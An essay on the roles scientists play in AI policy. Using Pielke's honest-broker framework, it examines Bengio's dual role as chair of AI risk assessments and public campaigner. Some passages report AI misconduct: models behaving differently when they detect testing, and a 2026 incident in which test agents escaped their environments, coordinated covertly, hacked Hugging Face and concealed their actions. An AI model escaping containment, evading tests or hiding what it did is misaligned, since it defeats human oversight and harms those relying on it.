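# Honest brokers and issue advocates: AI scientists who both assess and campaign

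## The roles scientists can play in policy

Governments have begun to commission reports from panels of scientists on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it might cause. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, appeared in full editions in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of another panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that it may inform policy decisions but not recommend any. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he also campaigns in public for limits on AI. People disagree about whether one scientist can properly do both, and they debate it in terms taken from an older literature on science advice, most of it about climate,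 medicine and the environment.

### Assessment, recommendation and advocacy

An assessment reports what the evidence shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. In a recommendation, the adviser also tells the body that asked for advice which course to take. Advocacy is public argument for a particular policy or narrow set of policies, whether or not anyone has asked for it.

If a panel reports that current safety tests miss a certain kind of failure, it has made an assessment. If it tells a ministry to require a second round of testing, it has made a recommendation. If one of its members then writes a newspaper article urging parliament to ban the systems that failed, she is an advocate. The same person can do all three in a week, so it is hard to settle the dispute over Bengio and others like him by looking at job titles.

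*Science and decision-making*, a chapter in Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007), defines policy as a decision, meaning a commitment to a particular course of action, and politics as the bargaining and compromise by which people pursue the ends they want. On these definitions, an adviser can be useful to policy while staying out of much of politics. The book, written when Pielke was a political scientist at the University of Colorado, is about how far out an adviser can stay.

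### Pielke's four roles

In an April 2007 column, Pielke used the example of a sick child to explain the book's scheme. Al Gore, the former US vice president, had just told Congress that if your baby has a fever, you go to the doctor, and if the doctor says to intervene, you act. Pielke noted that the parents in this story can only obey, and wrote that real doctors have several ways of dealing with parents.

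A doctor acting as a pure scientist might publish a study showing that ibuprofen lowers fevers and leave it in the journals for others to find. As a science arbiter, she answers factual questions when asked, such as when a feverish child's parents want to know the risks and benefits of ibuprofen compared with acetaminophen. As an issue advocate, she hands them a packet of medicine and tells them to give it to the child. As an honest broker of policy alternatives, she explains the options, from waiting to various medicines, and what might follow from each.

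In *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, Pielke (2015) wrote that issue advocates want to reduce the scope of choice, often to a single option, while honest brokers want to clarify or sometimes enlarge it. His stock example of a broker is a travel website, which lists the flights and lets the customer pick. He doubts that any real scientist fits the role of pure scientist, since research money comes with expectations of relevance. The roles are ideal types, and in his book's opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, he allowed that real behaviour only comes closer to one or another.

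In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his 2007 book, Pielke grants issue advocates a "noble role" in any democracy, but he objects that advocacy crowds out the other roles, especially brokering.

"Honest broker" causes more confusion, because in ordinary speech it means a neutral referee. The Impact Analysis blog post *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009) objected when the journalist John Tierney used the phrase to ask whether President Obama's science advisers were pushing their own agendas. In Pielke's sense, a broker works closely with policy and needs to know, for example, what a licensing scheme is and what it costs. A report that sets out evidence but lists no policy options is the work of a science arbiter, however fair-minded its authors are. A mandate to inform without recommending, like the UN Panel's, allows both arbitration and brokering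 and rules out only narrowing the choices.

### The two questions behind the roles

Pielke derived the roles from two questions, one about science and one about democracy. *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), Sheila Jasanoff's critical review of his book, explains both clearly. Jasanoff is a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make and use scientific knowledge.

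Views of science differ on whether it settles policy or only informs it. In what Pielke calls the linear model, people must first agree on the science, which then leads to political agreement and action. A stronger version holds that the facts alone compel a particular policy. In the stakeholder model, as Jasanoff's review in American Scientist (2008) describes it, science that bears on policy is not free of values, and the people who will use the knowledge should have some influence on what gets studied.

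The question about democracy is what experts owe it. In one answer, named after James Madison, the fourth US president, politics is a contest among interest groups, and experts join in like anybody else, using their knowledge to help the side they favour. The other comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Pielke (2025), in *The Politicization of Expertise*, quotes as calling democracy "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and experts". On this view, the public cannot master every subject, so experts serve it by making the choices clear. Combining the two questions gives a grid of four boxes.

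| | Linear model: science comes first | Stakeholder model: science and its users influence each other |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: groups compete, and experts have no special duty to clarify choices | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: experts clarify choices for others | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The pure scientist fits Madison's view of democracy as competition among interest groups because, once she publishes her paper, any group can use it to support its case. She has no duty to the people making the decision beyond getting the result right.

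Pielke objects to the linear model. According to the American Scientist review, he draws on findings that more research often increases uncertainty instead of ending a conflict, that people sometimes settle a conflict of values without new science, and that insisting on science first can politicize the science. This last effect can occur because, if everyone accepts that the facts will decide the policy, anyone who cares about the policy has a reason to dispute the facts.

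The law sometimes gives opponents of a regulation a strong reason to attack the science behind it. *Devaluing Science*, the legal scholar Jonathan Adler's 2007 review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant once it is found to endanger health. Adler thinks Pielke puts too much of the blame on scientists' own choices. The example supports him, because such a finding leads to regulation under the Act however modest scientists are about what it implies.

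### Tornado politics and abortion politics

To show when science can settle a matter, Pielke asks readers to imagine sitting in an auditorium with 50 other people. Someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and the group must decide whether to go down to the basement. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community.

In both cases the group has to decide what to do. Everyone facing the tornado wants to live, so once they know where it is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is, the argument is more or less over. In the abortion debate, nothing a scientist could say about fetal development would bring the two sides together. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007), by David Pannell of the University of Western Australia, reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts. People facing the tornado use information to evaluate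 their options and want a comprehensive analysis, while people arguing over abortion use it to justify a position they already hold and are better served by a selective one. Pielke does not think either kind of politics is superior.

His rule for choosing a role follows from the contrast. A scientist first asks whether the people involved in a decision agree on the outcome they want, and whether there is little doubt about which action would bring it about. If both answers are yes, she is in tornado politics and can stick to facts, as an arbiter if she wants to deal with decision-makers and as a pure scientist if she doesn't. If either answer is no, more facts will not settle the argument, and she has to choose whether to narrow the options, as an advocate, or lay them out, as a broker.

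The uncertainty in Pielke's second condition is about what result an action will have. A group could be quite sure that a danger exists and still not know whether any proposed measure would reduce it. Pielke adds that situations meeting both conditions "are rarely controversial", which suggests that a scientist in a public dispute is probably not in such a situation.

### Which case AI risk resembles

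Neither Pielke's 2015 summary of the scheme nor his later newsletter version, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, mentions AI, so what follows extends his rule to it.

Parts of the subject do resemble the tornado example. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a terrorist make a pathogen, and testers can investigate whether a particular model could give such help. A scientist who believes that advanced AI might kill everyone could argue that the whole subject is like this, because almost everyone values survival and would therefore agree on the need to act if the danger is real.

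Agreement about the outcome is not enough under Pielke's rule, which also requires that the link between action and result be well understood. It is far from settled whether a licensing scheme would make a catastrophe less likely, or whether a pause would do so or instead hand the lead to a less careful developer.

Agreement on values also weakens once safety requires giving something up. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Ho (2025) contrasts the European Union, which has made substantial progress in enacting AI regulation, with the Trump administration, which has prioritized American dominance in AI, and remarks that the two appear to differ in their fundamental values and objectives. Two governments could therefore accept the same assessment and still adopt opposite policies.

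AI risk raises different kinds of questions. Whether a model can do a particular task is a question for a science arbiter. Whether governments should limit what companies may build is what Pielke calls "abortion politics," where his rule allows a scientist to act only as an issue advocate or an honest broker.

Jasanoff would object to sorting AI this way permanently. In her American Scientist review, she argues that the border between the two kinds of politics shifts as knowledge grows. Burning a lot of carbon used to be a matter of lifestyle, but because of climate science, people increasingly see it as harmful. She also argues that narrowing the options can serve the public. In 1984, Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing researchers to experiment on human embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, but not after. Jasanoff credits this expert compromise with calming a conflict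 that would otherwise have continued. Pielke's preference for widening choice does not explain that case well.

Her point about the shifting border is harder to assess because she and Pannell, two informed readers of the same book, classify climate change differently. Writing a year before her, Pannell picked it as the obvious case of an issue that scientists wrongly treat as a tornado. Their disagreement is a problem for the rule that scientists should classify an issue before choosing their role, and AI is no easier to classify than climate change. People who think disaster is close will see AI as a tornado, while those who doubt it will see a clash of values, and each group will think the other has picked the wrong role.

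### Stealth advocacy

Pielke most sharply criticizes what he calls stealth issue advocacy, which he defines in the fever column as an effort to reduce the scope of choice under the guise of offering purely scientific or technical advice. The stealth advocate belongs in the advocate's box of the table but claims to be in one of the two boxes on the left.

Stealth advocacy usually works by moving an argument from disputed values to shared ones. The New Atlantis review gives the example of the American fight over embryonic stem cells. Researchers stressed the cures that the cells might bring, while their opponents stressed the promise of adult stem cells, which do not require destroying an embryo. Both sides seemed to be making forecasts about medicine, but their real disagreement was over the moral status of the embryo. Any side can use this technique. In the climate debate, some stealth advocates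 overstate how certain the science is, while others dwell on its uncertainties when they really object to the cost of cutting emissions.

Convictions can bias advice in this way, as money can. Pielke asks how parents would regard the doctor's view of ibuprofen if they learned that its manufacturer had paid her $50,000 last year, or that she belonged to a religious group that promotes treating sick children without medicine. Most institutions consider a payment a conflict of interest, but usually not a conviction. Pielke lists them together because either can shape what the doctor passes off as plain fact.

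Pielke also holds that experts who speak without political context become stealth advocates, whatever they intend. In the 2015 summary, he describes a lunch with members of the US National Academy of Sciences who told him that they took no side and only wanted to improve public understanding. He replied that once an issue is politicised, each side already has its own science, and one of them will use any expert statement made without political context to support its case.

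Calling scientists stealth advocates because someone else exploits their words stretches the idea a long way, since they have deceived no one unless they hid a preference. Under that broad definition, a careful arbiter in a heated field can be guilty simply by answering a question, and the charge becomes very hard to rebut. The narrower definition, limited to hidden preferences, is more useful. It also offers a remedy, which is for scientists to say when they are acting as advocates and to name the values that lead them from the finding to the policy.

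Pielke's concern is that science will count for less and less in policy if the public comes to see scientific conclusions as an extension of scientists' politics. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how people will react, and his typology gives no way to measure those reactions.

### Why committees broker better than individuals

Pielke doubts that one person can do the job of arbiter or broker on a contested issue. There are usually several views of what the science says and what could be done about it, everyone has biases, and nobody knows everything that matters. He concludes in the 2015 summary that both jobs are "best done by committee", preferably an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers.

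According to a review in the journal *Minerva*, which Impact Analysis quotes with page references, Pielke's book also holds that honest brokers are usually interdisciplinary advisory bodies, because they have to draw on diverse perspectives. The example is the former US Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports for Congress set out a range of policy options and showed how each related to disagreements over both science and policy. The book argues for such bodies on grounds of legitimacy as well as practicality.

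An episode from 2006 illustrates what Pielke wants from scientists. Climate scientists were arguing over whether global warming was making hurricanes worse, and interest groups had enlisted researchers whose views suited them. Kerry Emanuel of MIT, who was deeply involved in the argument, got nine colleagues from both sides to sign a joint statement that the dispute should not distract from the main hurricane problem facing the United States, the growing concentration of people and wealth on vulnerable coasts. Pielke praised the statement as responsible leadership, but noted that the major media, apart from *The New York Times*, and the advocacy groups almost completely ignored it.

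He advises any scientist who joins an assessment to check whether the group includes people who disagree with her, and to ask for them if it doesn't. But he complains that even some of the most authoritative advisory bodies have slipped into advocacy and lost legitimacy as a result.

A committee's members can still advocate policies elsewhere. Pielke says he strongly advocated a carbon tax while helping a US National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering. He doesn't say what the committee's subject was, so this may not be a dual role in the strict sense, which requires the assessment and the campaign to concern the same thing. But it shows that he applies the roles to what a person is doing at a given moment, and expects people to move between them.

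### One finding in every role

AI researchers have reported that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A safety test is useful because behaviour in the test predicts behaviour afterwards, but a model that can tell testing from ordinary use may look safer in the test than it will be in use.

A pure scientist does research and publishes the results without concern for whether policymakers hear of them. For example, she might give a model the same tasks with and without clues that they belong to a test, report the difference in results and its margin of error, and go on to her next project.

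The science arbiter answers the ministry's factual questions, such as which models do this, how often and on what kinds of task, whether testers can hide the clues, and how confident a regulator can be that a model that passes will behave the same way in ordinary use. She answers as well as the evidence allows and says where the evidence is insufficient. When an official asks whether the government should therefore license AI models, she replies that this is not a factual question. The hardest question for her is whether the tests are "good enough", because it sounds factual but depends on how much risk the official is prepared to accept.

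The honest broker begins with that last exchange and sets out what a government could do, including nothing:

- With no new rule, developers go on improving their tests at their own pace. This costs the public purse least and leaves the public relying on the developers' judgement.
- Incident reporting would oblige companies to tell an authority when a model misbehaves in use. It would catch what the tests missed, but only after the event.
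- Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a reason to look hard at each model. They would have to set their premiums with the help of the same doubtful tests.
- Licensing would make release depend on official approval. If approval depends on tests that a model can recognise, a licence may promise more than it delivers, so the scheme would need better tests or other evidence.
- A pause on more capable models would buy time to improve the tests. It would also delay whatever good those models might do, and it would be difficult to enforce across borders.

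She stops there because the government and its voters should decide how to weigh a delayed benefit against a risk that nobody can quantify.

The issue advocate argues for one policy. She might write, "Tests that a model can recognise do not protect the public, and I think that risk is unacceptable, so governments should halt the most powerful systems until we can do better." A second advocate could start from the same experiment and argue that governments should wait, because testing is too immature to write into law and regulation would lock in bad methods. Both report the finding accurately, but they disagree about which mistake would be worse, and both say so.

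A stealth advocate leaves out the value judgement behind a policy position. One might say, "The science is clear that these models cannot safely be released," while another in the opposite camp might say, "There is no scientific basis for regulation at this stage." Both statements sound like impartial findings, but each contains a judgement about acceptable risk that no experiment on test detection could have produced. Adding a clause that begins "because I believe" would turn either statement into open advocacy.

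### Later refinements

The honest broker is the role Pielke most wants filled, but he describes it the least. Reviewers in the journal *Policy Sciences* called this the book's biggest shortcoming, and Pielke (2009) accepted the criticism as "well taken". Jasanoff ended her review by arguing that advisers would instead do best as honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, open about the limits of their information and the extent of their uncertainty. An AI assessment comes close to this when it reports that experts disagree and explains why, which is less demanding for its authors than surveying every possible law.

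*Roles of scientists as policy advisers on complex issues* (Spruijt, Knol and colleagues, 2014) examined how the many theories of advice fit together. It analysed 267 publications and found five clusters of authors, each drawing on its own literature. The clusters agreed that an expert's role depends on the type of problem and on other parties, such as the public and stakeholders. They disagreed about how far roles can vary and whether advisers need to spell out their differing viewpoints. The paper also found that the research had stayed mostly theoretical, with limited empirical evidence for the roles it described. The same is true of Pielke's scheme, which is useful for describing what advisers do but provides only weak evidence about the effects.

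In a later pilot study by the same group, *Expert views on their role as policy advisor*, Spruijt, Knol and colleagues (2018) found that experts on electromagnetic fields, particulate matter and antimicrobial resistance held different views of the adviser's job, partly depending on their research field. If that carries over to AI, a panel of computer scientists, economists and lawyers may disagree about the panel's purpose before considering the evidence.

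*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, revives an idea directly relevant to scientists who hold both roles, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". Like an open advocate, the thoughtful partisan accepts that all analysis serves some interests and values and not others, but she uses it to help people solve a problem together rather than to narrow their choice. Pielke insists that his framework has no hidden or alternative roles, yet none of its roles fits the thoughtful partisan. In his terms, she has an advocate's commitments but behaves like a broker, and anyone who defends the dual role has to believe that this combination is possible.

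## Who holds both roles in AI

Yoshua Bengio has led both of the main international assessments of AI and signed several of the best-known appeals for limits on the technology. Others also hold both roles, and at least one of them opposes policies that he supports. The mandates of the two assessments restrict what the documents contain much more than what their authors do elsewhere.

### The Safety Report

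The Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared review of the science. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and supplied the secretariat. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, published the terms in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, and produce no new research. It would help governments make policy but "not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

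In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described the interim edition of May 2024 and said his model for it was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. More than 70 experts contributed, including 32 nominees of governments and international bodies and 26 senior advisers. The report covered subjects from biased outputs and disinformation to job losses and loss of human control, but made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

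Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have no such power over the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the more than 100 independent experts who contributed, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content. The report's contributors' page adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

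The advisory panel advises Bengio as chair, so he probably has more influence over the text than any government's nominee. He spoke about the limits on that influence at a session on the report in India in February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are sure of. He added that this takes a group of people who can catch one another's lapses, because anyone can be biased, himself included.

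### The UN Panel

The UN first sought advice on AI from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres created in 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, it had a one-year term and 39 members, including technology executives, officials and academics. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments.

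The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the Panel must issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its main product is "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Panel may not make recommendations, although the body that proposed it was set up to make them. Military uses of AI are outside the Panel's remit.

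Guterres drew up a list of 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Around the time of their first meeting, on 3 March, they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

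The Panel controls its own text. Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026), a report on that first meeting, described the assessments as independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN. The co-chairs can meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, but the Assembly does not approve the findings.

The term "non-prescriptive" applies to what the Panel publishes. Candidates must commit to scientific independence and integrity in Panel activities, but the resolution has no rule on which policies members may support elsewhere or which title they should use when they do.

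### The missing layer of policy options

In Pielke's terms, both bodies are closer to a science arbiter than to an honest broker. They report what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the known safeguards work, but they do not set out a government's options.

The Safety Report goes slightly further than a pure arbiter would. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, told the session in India that it keeps to its mandate by setting out the best available evidence, but that each section ends with "some nods to policy", which discuss what the findings imply for policymakers. These fall well short of comparing specific policies, such as a licensing scheme and an insurance requirement.

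Bengio told the same session that a step was missing between the science and the political decision. He called the ban on recommendations "a great mandate", but he thought natural scientists, economists and other social scientists could together draw up "scientifically grounded policy options", including doing nothing, with the expected consequences of each. He said the experts should not choose among the options, because policymaking involves tension between values, objectives and interests. He did not use Pielke's term, but the role he described is very close to Pielke's definition of an honest broker.

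Digital Watch's summary of the session credits Nelson with the same idea, but the transcript does not support this. When her turn came, she talked about common standards for testing AI. Earlier, she had gone beyond listing options and said that "some sort of guardrails and regulatory regime" needed to come next.

Neither mandate appears to forbid the step Bengio described, since listing options fairly doesn't mean recommending any of them. Without such a list, a minister who finishes the Safety Report has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do, and many of the people offering it are advocates, who have included the report's own chair.

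### Bengio's appointments and campaigns

| Date | Work on official assessments | Public campaigns and related work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | Signs an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| May 2023 | | Signs a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI |
| November 2023 | Britain commissions him to chair the Safety Report | |
| May 2024 | Delivers the interim edition | |
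| August 2024 | | Supports SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety |
| January 2025 | Publishes the first full edition | |
| June 2025 | | Launches LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory |
| September 2025 | | Signs a call for international red lines on AI |
| October 2025 | | Signs a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| February 2026 | Publishes the second full edition and joins the UN Panel | |
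| March 2026 | Becomes co-chair of the UN Panel; his last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ends | |
| September 2026 | The UN Panel publishes its first thematic brief | Urges the Security Council to have frontier AI licensed and insured |

Bengio had already taken a public position when Britain appointed him, having signed both an open letter and a statement on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter is plainly advocacy, but the statement is a borderline case because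 it names a priority without proposing a policy.

Bengio's dual role in the strict sense began that November, and his later campaigns were often more specific. While the first full edition was in preparation, he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols. The governor vetoed it.

Bengio was chairing the work on the second edition when the two appeals of autumn 2025 came out. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and strong public support for building them. Bengio's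 support for the appeals was already public when the General Assembly voted to appoint him to the UN Panel less than four months later.

LawZero is harder to place in the table because founding a laboratory is not the same as promoting a law. It researches AI systems that would be safe by design, which gives Bengio an institutional stake in one technical answer to the problems he assesses. He has not hidden the connection. The contributors' page of the 2026 Safety Report lists LawZero among his affiliations, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* names him as LawZero's co-president.

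When Bengio speaks for an assessment, he usually stops short of recommending policy. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that the ball was "in policymakers' hands". When the UN Panel released its preliminary report that summer, the United Nations quoted him as co-chair saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He added that policymakers needed to understand these systems to act effectively. In both cases he put pressure on governments without recommending a specific measure.

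Bengio's last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and it is unclear who has led the series since. By September, his relevant official post was co-chair of the UN Panel.

### Three days in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, about this incident, on Monday 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

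The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarised the findings in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with agents' abilities. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

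The Panel also separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. Although it did not predict a severe loss of control, it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax. It reviewed practices from other high-risk fields. One of its members, the Australian engineer Qinghua Lu, said aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned from incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". That comes close to a recommendation, although Lu did not name a law or say who should pass it.

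At an event the same day, an AFP reporter asked Panel members about recent warnings from people who had worked at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said people had talked about AI risk as though either everyone would die or nothing much mattered. The truth was more nuanced, she said, and "you can't turn that into ideology".

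Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He said the trouble with shouting very loudly was that somebody else could do the same. He wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

On Tuesday, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Governments were now openly disputing international control of AI. The same day, a French official announced the speakers for a Security Council meeting on AI that France was convening. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Bengio would speak first and identified him as vice-chair of the Panel, though he was its co-chair.

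Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on Wednesday that AI agents had recently taken actions that would be crimes if a person had committed them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The meeting was the Council's first devoted specifically to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Bengio disputed the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and said the race resulted from their own choices. He said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it. He also said frontier AI "should be licensed like other critical technologies" and called for compulsory liability insurance.

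He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, which was not especially contentious. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the same meeting for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Licensing and insurance are more contentious. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should share best practices and not establish "a global regulatory scheme".

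In Pielke's terms, Bengio's speech was issue advocacy. He argued for a narrow set of measures without comparing them with alternatives or discussing what they would cost. The options layer he had described in February would have done both. He advocated openly, telling the Council what governments and companies should do.

In its brief, the Panel reviewed how other high-risk sectors manage dangerous systems, while Bengio cited medicine, aviation and nuclear energy in his speech as reasons to require licences for AI. The Panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control, but Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". The two statements are compatible, because he was also talking about terrorists misusing AI and about concentrated power, and he granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated". But a diplomat who heard only the speech would probably have been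 more alarmed than one who read only the press release.

It is less clear whether he spoke for the Panel. In the text on his website, he does not mention the Panel, its brief or any office he holds. Xinhua and The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* both identified him as the Panel's co-chair. The resolution that created the Panel provides for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly and for the Panel to present its annual report to the policy dialogue. It does not mention the Security Council, so the speech was not one of the duties it assigns.

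Other people can mention Bengio's official title even when he leaves it out of a speech. Much the same thing had happened a year earlier. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview of the Council's September 2025 debate, listed Bengio as a professor and as LawZero's co-president and scientific director. But Britain's representative told the Council that one of the day's speakers chaired the Safety Report, according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025).

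### Others with a role in both

Maria Ressa has also campaigned. In September 2025 she announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week, about a year before she warned against turning AI risk into ideology. Both co-chairs of the UN Panel had therefore backed international prohibitions on some kinds of AI before they took office. Ressa is a journalist, not a scientist, but the Panel's mandate applies to its reports whatever their authors' professions.

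Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He is a senior adviser to the Safety Report. He signed the extinction statement, the call for red lines and the call to prohibit superintelligence, but not the letter asking for a pause. He campaigns as prominently as Bengio, but as one of many advisers he has far less say over the report than Bengio, who chairs it.

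Some people who oppose such limits also hold both roles. The catalogue entry for the 2026 Safety Report in APO's *Yoshua Bengio* lists Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, as a contributor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan argued that governments should make society more resilient to AI's harms and be wary of restricting powerful AI to a few developers, for instance through licensing. A rule against holding both roles would apply to Kapoor as well as to Bengio. If it covered only the people in charge of the report, Kapoor could go on arguing for his position, because he is just one of more than 100 contributors.

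The United Nations lists several company employees on its Panel besides Barral: Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce; and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Working for a company that develops or sells AI gives a member an interest in the Panel's findings, but the member has a dual role only if they also argue for a policy in public. Barral's remark about fear, for example, concerned how people talk about AI, not what governments should do. Large technology companies lobby governments over AI, though, so a member can have a stake in a campaign without taking part in it.

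## The case for keeping the roles apart

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report stops its chair from campaigning. People who think this is a mistake want a rule that whoever leads an assessment should not campaign on its subject until the job is over. They argue that listeners cannot tell a campaigning chair's findings from her preferences, that her campaigning gives opponents an easy reason to ignore the findings, and that she has more say over policy than an unelected expert should have.

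Pielke supplies much of the reasoning for keeping the roles apart but does not accept it as a rule, since he argued for a carbon tax while helping an advisory committee. Robert Lackey, a fisheries science professor at Oregon State University who spent 27 years at a US Environmental Protection Agency research laboratory, is stricter. He complains that his profession has come to tolerate policy advocacy by scientists and that some colleagues even encourage it.

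### Preferences built into findings

Lackey's main target is what he calls normative science, which is information that appears neutral about policy but contains an embedded preference for a particular policy or class of policies. His favourite example is "ecosystem health". A biologist who calls a river unhealthy seems to be reporting a measurement, but somebody first had to decide what state the river ought to be in. As Lackey points out, the public hears that healthy is good and that any other condition is undesirable. A farmer who depends on a dam upstream might prefer the altered river, and no measurement of the water could show that he is wrong.

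Pielke (2006), in a blog post also called *Normative Science*, wrote that the argument had much broader relevance than fisheries. In AI, calling safeguards "inadequate" or a test "good enough" depends partly on how much risk people will accept. If the report's chair is also asking governments to require licences, a reader may wonder whether "inadequate" describes the test results or the chair's tolerance for risk. Most readers can't check, because they lack the expertise and rely on the report for it.

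The UN Panel's co-chairs presented its preliminary report to reporters on 1 July 2026. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Maria Ressa describes the report's "strongest directional claim", which is that governance urgently needs to shift from content moderation to the design of whole systems. "You don't police individual pieces of content," she added. This claim expresses a preference between two kinds of regulation, however good the evidence behind it. Ressa also said that she had been warning about online information for a decade. A reporter listening to her would have found it hard to separate the Panel's finding from her own cause.

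Lackey objects to preferences that listeners cannot see, but he does not want scientists to keep quiet. In *Normative science* (2004), he wrote that fisheries scientists are obliged to contribute to policy analysis. He has since conceded, in a talk also titled *Normative Science*, that science is not free of values.

This does not rule out a chair who campaigns openly, since she has hidden nothing. Readers then know that she wants licences, but they can't tell which of the hundreds of judgements in a long report she would have made differently if she didn't, and she may not know herself.

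### A reason to dismiss the report

Lackey also warns that without a clear separation between science and advocacy, scientists collectively risk looking like one more pressure group. Pielke worried about the same thing in the Cato Institute's *When scientists politicize science*. He described how groups opposed to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, hailed a 2003 paper as "sound science" because it found the twentieth-century climate unexceptional. He expected that from advocates, but was more struck by scientists who were treating particular findings as belonging to a political side.

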